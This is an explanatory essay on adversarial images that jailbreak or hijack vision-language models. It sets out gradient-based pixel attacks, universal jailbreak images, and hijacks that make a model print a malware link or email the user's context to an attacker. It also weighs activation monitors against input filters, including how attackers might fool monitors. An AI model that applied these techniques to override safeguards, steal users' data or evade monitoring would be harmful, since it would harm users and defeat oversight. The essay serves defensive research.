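# Adversarial images and the case for monitoring a model's activations instead of filtering its inputs

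## How images enter a language model and where a defence can look

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini are early commercial examples. Most research uses openly published models, such as LLaVA and the Qwen-VL series, because anyone can inspect their weights.

Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. An input that gets a model to comply anyway is called a jailbreak, and images gave attackers a new way to make one. An attacker can use calculus to adjust a picture's pixels in small steps until the model behaves as the attacker wants. The result is called an adversarial image, and it may look like an ordinary photograph to a person.

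The traditional defence is an input filter, which inspects or alters the image before the model processes it. Some researchers would rather monitor the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer. They reason that an attack has to take effect somewhere inside the model, whatever the image looks like, and that a detector could pick it up there. However, an attacker who can tune pixels to fool the model might also tune them to fool the detector.

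### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its design is simple and later models keep most of it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from a vision encoder, a language model and a small connector between the two. It takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is 338,688 numbers.

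*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces what happens to those numbers. Software crops the picture to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The vision encoder, a network called CLIP trained to match pictures with captions, turns each patch into a vector. The connector then maps each vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings, producing 576 image embeddings.

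Text goes through fewer steps. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. It then joins the image and text vectors into one sequence, X = [image embeddings; text embeddings]. From here on, the language model runs the same computation on both. *A failure of Imagination*, a 2026 paper on the related Qwen2.5-VL, describes the patch vectors as simply put in the context "like the embedding of any other token".

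Inside the language model, every position in the sequence carries a vector, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Neo and colleagues, the vector at position i after layer l is

h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + f_i^l

where a is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and f is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. These vectors h are the activations, or hidden states. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

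The image embeddings do not correspond to words. Neo and colleagues note that they have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary at the input, and found that they become more readable in later layers. The decoding method may partly explain why the early layers are hard to read. *LatentLens* (2026) used a different technique and found that mostly between 60 and 85 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable across all layers, while the older method found fewer than 25 per cent in the lower layers. Either way, a defender cannot just translate the image embeddings back into a sentence and run a text filter over it.

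The newer Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. It also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, so the image enters at several levels, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its successor, Qwen3.5, was trained on mixed text and images from the start, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the same basic arrangement, in which an encoder produces visual tokens and a language model takes them in. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) points to an exception, Emu3, which converts images into tokens from a fixed, discrete set, much as other models do with text. This difference matters because the attacks depend on a smooth path from pixel to answer.

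### Tuning pixels by gradient

An attacker who wants the model to write a particular text y can define a loss, L(x) = −log p(y | x), which is small when the model is likely to write y after receiving the image x. The attacker then looks for an image with a low loss.

The gradient shows how to change each pixel value to lower the loss. For a single value x_j, it is the derivative ∂L/∂x_j, the rate at which the loss changes when that value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. If the derivative is −0.2, raising the value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.002. Changing one value has very little effect, but backpropagation, the standard training algorithm for neural networks, computes the derivatives for all 338,688 values in a single backward pass, and the small reductions from changing all of them add up.

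An attacker cannot adjust text in tiny steps the way they can an image, because there is no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) note in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that tokens are discrete and ordinary gradient descent is unlikely to work on them. Attackers have to search through token substitutions instead, with gradients as a rough guide at best. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) ran image and text attacks for the same number of steps with the same objective. The text attack used about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss.

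The usual method for images is projected gradient descent, which Qi and colleagues credit to Madry and colleagues. It works within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value, written as a fraction of 255. In outline:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The common version uses only the sign of each derivative, so all values move by the same amount.
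3. Clip. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the legal range goes back inside it.
4. Repeat. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds.

With ε = 16/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. If a step takes it to 139, clipping reduces it to 136.

Pixels are discrete too, since an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the steps are so fine that it hardly matters. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) let the values vary continuously during optimisation and rounded them afterwards. Rounding shifts a value by at most half a level, while an attack is often allowed to change each value by up to 8 or 16 levels. Rounding an optimised vector to the nearest word can move it much further and undo the optimisation.

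### What the attacker knows and wants

Everything so far assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Liu and colleagues also distinguish grey-box access, where the attacker may have the encoder's weights but not the language model's. This is realistic because many vision-language models reuse published encoders such as CLIP. A black-box attacker can also optimise an image on an open model and try it on the closed one, but most optimised images do not transfer between models in this way.

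An attacker may have all of a model's weights without knowing that the model is monitored. Many experiments test this case. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with the defence in mind, is harder to defend against.

Carlini and colleagues also distinguish attacks by who is attacking whom. A malicious user who wants the model to break its developer's rules has no need to hide anything, so the image can look like coloured static. A malicious third party plants an image where an honest user's assistant will load it, such as on a web page. A small ε is useful mainly in this second case, because a person may look at the image first.

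### Three places to inspect

A defence can examine the input, the model's internal computation, or the output. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks of text models, sorts existing systems this way, and the scheme also applies to images.

An input filter works from the raw image and prompt, so it needs no access to the protected model and can reject a request before the model runs. However, as *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes, it can base its decision only on information in the input. This is a severe limit for images. A filter can read a harmful instruction typed into a picture or recognise a photograph of a weapon, but it has no direct evidence of what a faint pattern of pixel changes will do to a particular model. That effect depends on the model's weights, which the filter does not use.

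An activation monitor reads the hidden states while the model processes the input. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely the hidden states at several layers align with words of refusal such as "sorry" and "cannot", combines the measurements into one score, and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) also reaches a verdict in one pass, before the model has generated any text. The hidden states give these monitors evidence that an input filter lacks, but reading them requires white-box access, which Wang and colleagues consider the main limitation. The company that runs a closed model has this access, but customers who use the model through an interface don't. Activations are also long lists of unlabelled numbers, so someone has to work out from examples which patterns indicate an unsafe input, and the quality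 of those examples limits how well the monitor works.

An output classifier judges the text that the model produces. It doesn't need to examine the image, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever caused it. It has to wait for the text, which adds delay. Its main weakness is that it can miss an attack when the answer looks fine on its own. For example, Bailey and colleagues made images that caused LLaVA to insist on a false claim about the Eiffel Tower, which a classifier built to catch dangerous instructions would not flag.

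With any of these in place, an attack has to meet two conditions to succeed. As Wang and colleagues define it, the guardrail must let the interaction through and the model must still produce harmful content. An adaptive attacker, though, may only need to add a second term to the loss to target both conditions.

### The argument in premises

The case for monitoring activations, set out in steps, goes as follows:

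1. The image channel gives an attacker far more room than text does.
2. Gradients reach that channel, so the attacker can search it efficiently.
3. An adversarial image need contain nothing that looks harmful.
4. An attack that works must still change the model's internal state in a recognisable way.
5. Therefore a defence should read that state.

Qi and colleagues support the first premise by counting possible inputs. A 224-by-224 image fills 32 token positions in a model called MiniGPT-4, and there are about 10^362,507 such images. Thirty-two tokens of text, from a dictionary of ten thousand words, allow 10^128 combinations. The comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because vast numbers of those images will have the same effect on the model. The advantage depends on how many different behaviours the attacker can select, which only experiments can determine.

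The second premise follows from the architecture when the path from pixel to answer is smooth and the attacker has the weights. Experiments on open models support it. Text is less certain to remain the harder target. Qi and colleagues say that they have no theoretical guarantee and that better discrete search may narrow the gap. Carlini and colleagues conjecture that improved text attacks may reach the same level of control as image attacks. If they are right, images would no longer be a special case, and the argument for monitoring the model's activations would apply equally to text.

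Experiments support the third premise too. Qi and colleagues got their effect with a picture of a panda, altered by at most 16 levels out of 255, and the changes that Bailey and colleagues made are barely perceptible. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that an adversarial example need not produce an obviously abnormal confidence score in a vision model's final output. These findings rule out filters that only check what the picture shows, but not every input filter, since software can measure patterns that people overlook.

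The fourth premise, which is the disputed one, combines two claims. The first is that a successful attack changes the model's internal state. This is nearly a theorem, because the model computes its answer from its activations, and if the altered image left them all unchanged, the answer would be unchanged too. The second is that a monitor can recognise the change, which is an empirical question. The monitor has no clean copy of the image for comparison, so it has to distinguish the activations of an attacked input from those of everything else people send, including holiday photographs, X-rays and screenshots of spreadsheets.

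There is evidence in favour. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports strong and consistent signals of jailbreaks in the internal representations of several families of text models, and takes this as a sign that adversarial intent leaves a stable signature. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that activation monitors can in many cases be harder to bypass than text-only filters, because they are tied to the model's own computation. (It recommends them alongside input and output filters, though, which is a weaker conclusion than the fifth step if one reads that step as a case for doing without filters.)

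But much of this evidence is narrow. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) argues that studies that find a clean separation between benign and malicious prompts typically test a single attack pattern on small datasets with little variety among the benign examples. A monitor can do well in such tests just by learning to tell the two datasets apart.

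A more basic objection is that activations are a differentiable function of the pixels, so the gradients of premise two also reach any layer a monitor might read. *Mind the Spike* (2026) describes a white-box attack that uses small pixel changes to create or remove a particular internal activation state in open vision-language models, without optimising the answer. An attacker can therefore steer the model's activations directly, but this attack had only one goal, and fooling a monitor while keeping a jailbreak intact is harder. The fourth premise depends on whether an adaptive attacker can do both at once.

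### How good a detector has to be

"Recognisable" is a matter of degree, which researchers measure in two main ways. A detector scores each input and flags those above a threshold the operator picks. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that get flagged. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

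If a detector gives three attacks scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four benign images scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one attack and one benign image. The attack has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector catches two of the three attacks and flags one of the four benign images. Few operators could accept that 25 per cent false-positive rate, although an AUROC of 0.92 sounds good.

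The trouble grows when attacks are rare, as they presumably are in most real traffic. Imagine a much better detector, which catches 95 per cent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Its AUROC must be at least 0.94. On a balanced test set it looks superb. On a million images of which one in ten thousand is an attack, nearly everything it flags is innocent:

| | Test set: 500 attacks, 500 benign | Live traffic: 100 attacks, 999,900 benign |
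|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Benign images flagged | 5 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 99% | 0.9% |

For even half of the flags to be genuine in the second case, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one benign image in ten thousand. The operator can lower the rate by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks. The AUROC doesn't show how many more, because two detectors with the same AUROC can miss very different shares of attacks at such a low false-positive rate. Azov and colleagues report the trade-off between false positives and missed attacks for their detector and stress how much depends on calibration, meaning where the operator sets the threshold and what traffic is used to set it.

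## One image that overrides many refusals: Qi and colleagues, 2023

For about a decade, adversarial images were mainly a problem for classifiers. An attacker could make a classifier give the wrong label by slightly changing some pixels. A vision-language model can fail in many more ways, because it writes free text and its developer has trained it to refuse some requests. In June 2023, Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Stanford tested whether a single image could undo the refusal training for harmful requests in general.

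Qi and colleagues wanted a universal attack, an image that someone could make once and then attach to any request. Earlier attacks of this kind on language models had aimed at particular outputs chosen in advance. A universal image is more dangerous because it can spread over the internet to people who don't know how to make one.

### Sixty-six sentences and no request

The group collected 66 derogatory sentences, of which 21 were about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about humanity as a whole. They then tuned an image x to minimise

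L(x) = −Σ log p(y_i | x), summed over i = 1 to 66

where y_i is the i-th sentence. This is the loss from the previous section, added up over 66 target texts, and it contains no harmful request. The researchers added requests only afterwards, when they tested the finished image.

The probabilities of the 66 sentences can't add up to more than 1. Even a perfect image could therefore give them an average probability of only 1/66, so the average loss per sentence can't fall below ln 66, or about 4.2. With just one target sentence, the loss could fall to zero, and the model would recite that sentence. An image could lower the loss by making the model memorise the 66 sentences, or by making it more hostile in general, which would raise the probability of all of them. The formula doesn't favour either outcome, so the researchers had to try the image on other requests to find out what it did.

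Qi and colleagues had reason to expect a broad effect from their attack, which they describe as technically identical to prompt tuning except that the task is malicious. In prompt tuning, a developer leaves the model's weights alone and uses a small set of examples to optimise the input that comes before the user's text. This can work about as well as retraining the weights, and the model generalises beyond the examples. For instance, a prompt tuned on a few dozen labelled film reviews may get the model to label new reviews. In the attack, the 66 sentences serve as examples of a "jailbroken mode", and the model extrapolates from them to other kinds of harmful behaviour.

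This explanation fits the results below, but the experiments test it only through the model's answers. They also lack a control image tuned in the same way towards 66 harmless sentences. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the sentences' hostile content and how much from optimised images in general, which may push the model into states that its safety training never covered.

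### Forty harmful instructions

The main target was MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model built on an open language model called Vicuna. The researchers wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories and sampled ten answers to each. They reviewed the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if the model produced the harmful content the instruction asked for. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Unconstrained" means the attack began from random noise and could set the pixels to any legal value.

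| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Adversarial image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Adversarial image, unconstrained | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
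| Adversarial text, unconstrained | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The disinformation and violence columns are the best evidence that the effect spread beyond the 66 sentences, which cover neither subject. Within identity attacks, the model also insulted groups that the sentences don't target, including religious minorities and people with disabilities.

Qi and colleagues tested two requests more closely, sampling 100 answers to each. When asked how to get away with murdering a spouse, MiniGPT-4 refused 70 per cent of the time with a benign image and complied 78 per cent of the time with the ε = 16/255 image. When asked for hate speech against humanity, which is much closer to the 66 sentences, it refused 98 per cent of the time with the benign image and complied 83 per cent of the time with the ε = 16/255 image.

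A larger perturbation budget did not always produce more harmful answers. The harmful shares for violence and hostility to humanity both peaked at ε = 32/255, although some of this may be noise. Judging from the percentages, the 40 instructions seem to divide into 13, 9, 15 and 3 across the four categories. If so, each figure in the last column is based on 30 answers, and the gap between 63.3 and 73.3 per cent is three answers. On the same split, the harmful share of all 400 answers rose from about 40 per cent with the benign image to about 82 per cent with the unconstrained one.

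That 40 per cent is a high baseline. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to about half of the requests for disinformation or violence even with an ordinary picture. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it had learned to refuse by imitation, evidently not very well. The attack therefore had less safety training to overcome than in a better-protected model. Still, the effect was large. The strongest image in each of the first three categories removed between 71 and 83 per cent of the remaining harmless answers.

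### A model with stronger safety training

The group ran a larger test with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. They paired the adversarial images with 1,225 of the most difficult openings, and an automated classifier, Perspective API, scored each continuation on six attributes such as profanity and threats. The share of continuations with at least one toxic attribute rose from 34.8 per cent with the benign image to 67.2 per cent with the strongest adversarial image. With a second classifier, Detoxify, the share rose from 29.1 to 61.4 per cent.

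The image made the model's output worse in general, but the effect was uneven and clearly reflected the 66 sentences used to make the image. Identity attacks, the main subject of those sentences, rose from 2.7 to as much as 17.4 per cent, while sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2 to 16.9 per cent.

Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which they considered the best-aligned open language model of the time. Its developers had trained it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers guide the training. When the group added vision, they kept the language model's weights fixed to preserve this training. An adversarial image at ε = 32/255 raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2 per cent with a clean image to 52.3 per cent, well above MiniGPT-4's rate without an attack.

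The LLaVA result is the most worrying number in the paper because a weak baseline can't explain it. It suggests that safety training on text gives limited protection against images, even when the language model itself received that training. However, the test measured toxic continuations of openings that invite insults, not responses to requests for instructions, so it doesn't show how many refusals the image would override.

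In a further test on MiniGPT-4, the group took 1,000 prompts from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers and ran the responses through OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool flagged 9.4 per cent of responses with a clean image and 24.7 per cent with the ε = 32/255 image. Some of the flagged responses contained self-harm instructions, which never appeared in the attack's examples. The true rates are probably higher, because tools like this miss a good deal of harmful text. The image is "universal" in that it makes harmful answers more likely across many kinds of request, but many individual requests will still fail.

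All these tests used small, open models. In the paper's 2024 version, Qi and colleagues note that OpenAI cited their work in its safety documentation for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They say OpenAI confirmed similar threats in private testing and added mitigations as a result. This is evidence of a general risk to commercial models, but not that these particular images worked on GPT-4V.

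### The same attack with text

To test whether images were easier to exploit than text, the group minimised the same loss using text. They put 32 text tokens in the positions that MiniGPT-4 gives to an image and allowed any tokens, even if the result looked unnatural.

Even with about 12 times the computation, the text attack ended with a higher loss than the image attack at ε = 16/255, the tightest budget. The difference in behaviour was less consistent. On RealToxicityPrompts, adversarial text produced toxic continuations 54.8 per cent of the time, nearly the same as the 53.6 per cent for the ε = 16/255 image. On violent instructions, adversarial text produced harmful output 24.0 per cent of the time, about half the rate with no attack. A lower loss on the 66 sentences evidently doesn't lead directly to more harm on other requests.

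The group acknowledged that the comparison also depends on the search method. They used AutoPrompt, which dates from 2020, and a better method might have narrowed the gap.

### When a failed attack proves little

Carlini and colleagues posted a study a few days later. They focused more on whether safety training holds up against the worst input an attacker can find than on making one image work everywhere. They began with text, using two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make a model output a particular toxic word or short phrase in the middle of a conversation. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens of their own message, but not the earlier conversation or the markers around it.

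Both methods mostly failed against Vicuna. ARCA succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time, and GBDA at most 1 per cent. Against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, ARCA succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time. An optimistic reading of this gap is that safety training works.

Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attacks were too weak to be conclusive, so they built a test with known solutions. For example, a language model nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it may write a closing bracket instead. The researchers used brute-force search to find rare exceptions like this in GPT-2. They then tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find a text that produced the same rare output, knowing that at least one existed.

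ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of these problems and GBDA 3.1 per cent. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6 and 9.5 per cent. A method that misses most of the solutions known to exist can't show that a model has none, so the poor results against Vicuna were very little evidence of its safety. The same applies to any defence, including an activation monitor, that looks strong because the attacks tried against it were weak.

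The image attacks were far more successful. Carlini and colleagues tuned images against two versions of MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and a fourth system called LLaMA Adapter, so that each model would begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. They succeeded in every case, within at most 500 steps. They had also found that a model that starts with harmful text tends to carry on in the same way, so controlling the opening is often enough. In one example, MiniGPT-4 gave advice on getting away with murder that it had refused to give without the image. (The advice was poor, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited ability.)

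They measured how far each image had moved from its starting point, using the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the other models. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, which seems inconsistent with averages that differ by a factor of only 3 to 4.5. Still, a model's design clearly affects how easy it is to attack.

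Carlini and colleagues' 100 per cent success rate is not comparable with the figures for the universal image, because they fitted images to particular targets and did not claim that one would work for other requests. Their test was also lenient. It counted any answer containing the target word as toxic, even when the model immediately retracted the word, as Vicuna sometimes did in the text experiments.

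### Text catches up

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks could match the image attacks. Their reasons were that image attacks had found input vectors that make the language model behave harmfully, and that existing text attacks missed solutions that existed. These reasons don't prove the conjecture, because an image can produce vectors that match no word, and the harmful vectors might all be of this kind.

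The conjecture was confirmed within weeks. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, 2023) described an improved search for text that an attacker can append to a request. The method made Vicuna produce 88 of 100 target strings exactly, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt, which Qi and colleagues had used for their text comparison, and none for GBDA. A single appended string could also work for many different requests, so text attacks can be universal too.

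Researchers have kept improving this kind of search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists refinements to the 2023 method, and *Claudini* (2026) describes automated research that discovers new attack algorithms. The amount of computation is still a problem, and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls the 2023 method "computationally extremely expensive". The twelvefold difference that Qi and colleagues measured applies to an older method, so it is a poor guide to the gap today. But text can achieve much the same thing as images, so the claim that images are the easier target now rests mostly on computation and convenience.

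White-box attacks have continued to work on vision-language models since then. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report on an attack competition, describes one entry that jailbroke two newer models on most of the harmful prompts tested, although it used a separate input for each prompt.

### Universality within one model

The two 2023 papers establish that an attacker with a model's weights can control it through an image, and that one image can weaken its refusals across many unrelated requests. This supports the first two premises of the argument for monitoring, at least for the open models of the time. The evidence doesn't extend far beyond the model under attack, because the universal images had weaker and less reliable effects on other models. These images also lost most of their effect when the researchers cleaned them with a purification filter, so the papers don't rule out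 input filters.

Universality bears on the fourth premise, that an attack must change the model's internal state in a recognisable way. If one image can override refusals of requests about murder, vaccines and religious minorities, it may cause the same internal change in each case. The idea of a jailbroken mode also suggests this. A monitor might learn to recognise that change from a few adversarial images and then catch others. However, neither paper looked for it in the activations, and the attackers had no reason to hide it.

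## Image hijacks: pictures that dictate the output

The universal images of Qi and colleagues made a model less likely to refuse, but someone still had to make a harmful request, and the attacker had little control over the wording of the answer. Later in 2023, Bailey and colleagues tried to make images that cause a model to carry out a behaviour of the attacker's choice whatever the user types. They call such an image a hijack. The behaviour doesn't have to be something the model would normally refuse. For example, the model could answer a question about pasta with a link to a malicious website.

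### Matching a behaviour

Their method, behaviour matching, extends the loss from the earlier attacks. Let C be a set of contexts, meaning the texts that a model might receive along with the image, and let B(c) be the answer that the attacker wants for context c. The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

L(x) = −Σ log p(B(c) | x, c), summed over every c in C

Qi and colleagues used 66 target sentences and no user text. Image hijacks pair each context in a set C with its own target and use the same image for all of them. If C is large and varied, the image can't depend on the details of any one prompt, so it has a good chance of also working on prompts outside C.

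The researchers used this loss for three goals:

- **Fixed string.** B(c) is always "Download the guide at malware.com for an interactive tour!"
- **Leaked context.** B(c) is a command that emails c to the attacker. The right answer is different for every context, so the image has to make the model copy its input into a template.
- **Jailbreak.** C is a set of harmful requests, and B(c) is an agreeable opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to…".

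Ideally, a jailbreak image would make the model answer like a version without safety training, but an attacker may not have that version. The attacker instead optimizes the image to make the model begin by agreeing to the request, hoping it will then go on to help.

### Imitating a prompt

The fourth goal was to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Writing thousands of examples of such answers would be hard, but it is easy to write a prompt with an instruction to treat the claim as fact. The group's second method, prompt matching, trains an image to have the same effect as that prompt.

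Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) failed when they tried the obvious way to do this, which is to tune the image until its embeddings match the prompt's. They report in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that no image's embeddings come close enough to the text's, and that the image encoder and the table of word embeddings come from different models. The method also failed in informal tests by Bailey and colleagues.

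Prompt matching compares outputs instead. For each context c, the attacker runs the model on the prompt followed by c and records q_t(v | c), the probability of each token v at position t of the answer. The attacker then removes the prompt and tunes the image to minimise

L(x) = −Σ q_t(v | c) log p_t(v | x, c), summed over contexts c, positions t and tokens v

where p_t is the model's probability when it receives the image and c alone. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

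Probabilities carry more information than finished answers. If a user asks for the capital of the United States, the model will write "Washington" with or without the prompt about the Eiffel Tower, so the text of the answer doesn't help train the image. But the prompt might raise the probability of "Rome" from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 (invented figures), and the loss reflects that change. The attacker can therefore use a general collection of instructions that has nothing to do with Paris or Rome.

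The failure to match embeddings is another reason a defender can't expect to read the hidden instruction from the image embeddings. Because the image and the prompt produce similar outputs, their activations might also become similar at some deeper layer, but Bailey and colleagues compared only the outputs.

### Results on LLaVA

The target was LLaVA LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. The group tested the fixed string and the leak on 1,000 instructions not used to make the images, the jailbreak on 100 harmful requests, and the false belief on 20 questions. They counted the fixed string as a success only if the answer matched it exactly, and the leak only if the email command was valid and contained the user's text. They judged the jailbreak and the false belief by hand. Success rates are percentages, and a dash marks a combination they didn't run.

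| Attack | Fixed string | Leaked context | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| ε = 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| ε = 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| ε = 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
| ε = 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
| ε = 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| Unconstrained image | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |
| Fixed patch, 7% of the image | 95 | 4 | – | – |
| Adversarial text, 32 tokens | 13.5 | 0 | 82 | – |

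The fixed-string attack always fails at 2/255 but succeeds 94 per cent of the time at 4/255. The smallest budgets are probably difficult partly because the image has to work on every prompt. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) made a separate image for each target and a single known prompt. They got the OpenFlamingo model to write "Please reset your password" 52 per cent of the time at 1/255 and every time at 4/255. The comparison is rough because the models differ and a longer target succeeded only 4 per cent of the time at 1/255.

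The false belief was much harder to produce. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 80 per cent for all four attacks and describes the perturbations as small, but the false belief passed 80 per cent only when the attacker could change the pixels without limit. When changes were limited to 8/255, it worked on one question out of 20. The unconstrained image did affect the model's reasoning rather than just making it recite a sentence. When asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the model named the Tiber.

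The unconstrained image also did worse on jailbreaks than images with a budget of 4/255 or more, although it gives the attacker the most freedom. Bailey and colleagues looked at the failures and concluded that the image had overfitted to its stand-in target. The model would write something like "Sure, here is how you make a bomb" and then stop, which scores almost perfectly on the loss but doesn't give the attacker the instructions. A tighter budget presumably prevented such a close fit, so the model went on to write them. The 64 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the attacker had less control, because the image still produced the output it was optimised to produce.

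Attackers often control only part of what a model views, such as one picture in a screenshot, so the group also tested square patches whose pixels could take any value. When the patch stayed in a fixed place, 60 by 60 pixels was enough for the fixed-string attack but almost useless for the leak attack, which needed 80 by 80 pixels, or about 13 per cent of the image, to reach a 79 per cent success rate. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half of the image for the fixed-string attack to work, and the leak attack succeeded only 36 per cent of the time even with a patch covering about four-fifths of the image.

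These moving patches also looked different, with recognisable shapes that included a downward arrow and words such as "malware" and "download". The researchers suggest that an image that has to work in any position can't exploit quirks of the model tied to one position, so it relies on features that mean the same thing everywhere. A filter that reads text in pictures might catch patches like these. However, they also survived added noise and JPEG compression better than the other hijacks the group tested.

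### Exact control and the text baseline

The group also attacked the same model with text, using the 2023 search method of Zou and colleagues to find 32 tokens to add to the end of every user message. At 8/255, the image jailbroke the model on 92 requests out of 100, against 82 for text, but at 4/255 it did worse than text. The image was much better at exact control. It produced the fixed string 99 per cent of the time, against 13.5 per cent for text, and the leak 73 per cent of the time, against zero.

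The likely reason is that thousands of different answers would count as helping with a harmful request in a jailbreak. The model can already write them, so the attacker only has to push it away from refusing. An email command, however, fails if one character in the function name is wrong. Producing such an exact output takes fine adjustments to the input, and pixels allow much finer adjustments than words do.

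Strict scoring exaggerates the gap. On the fixed string, the text attack's answers averaged about 12 single-character edits from the 58-character target, and most contained the whole target followed by junk, so a user would still have seen the malicious link. The text attack failed more clearly on the leak, where its answers averaged about 94 edits from the target and contained fragments of the command but not the user's text in the right place.

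The text attack's 32 tokens may also have been too few. The paper says an image takes up the same number in LLaVA, which looks like a mistake. The encoder divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the patch sizes in the paper imply images of 224 by 224 pixels, which would give 256 patches. An image should therefore take up 256 tokens if LLaVA keeps one for each patch, as LLaVA-1.5 does.

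Longer text attacks do much better. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used 256 tokens to make a LLaMA-2 chat model write a chosen series of random numbers every time. Other text made the model repeat its hidden instructions, including ones the attack had not been trained on, with a success rate of 90.4 per cent. The rate was 54.7 per cent when the attack also had to email those instructions to the attacker. They scored partial overlap with the target rather than exact matches, so these rates come from more lenient scoring than those for the hijacks, but they still show that text can produce both fixed outputs and leaks. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also used automatically generated text to attack the confidentiality of users' data in tool-using agents.

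Adversarial images give an attacker precise control over the output, and they are easier to find and to hide than adversarial text. A web page with 256 tokens of brackets and broken words looks odd to people, and any filter that measures how improbable a text is can flag it. A photograph perturbed at ε = 8/255 still looks like an ordinary photograph.

### When the user is the victim

Hiding the attack matters because the attacker is a third party, not the user, in every case except the jailbreak. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described this situation in July 2023 and suggested that the image could arrive by email, perhaps as the photo on a job application. The attacker can't see or change what the user asks, so the image has to work across many contexts to be useful.

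Someone might ask an assistant to choose a hotel from a travel site and include a bank account number so that it can pay. The hotels upload their own photographs, and one of those photographs could be a leaked-context hijack at ε = 8/255. The assistant would give the model the user's message, the page's text and that photograph.

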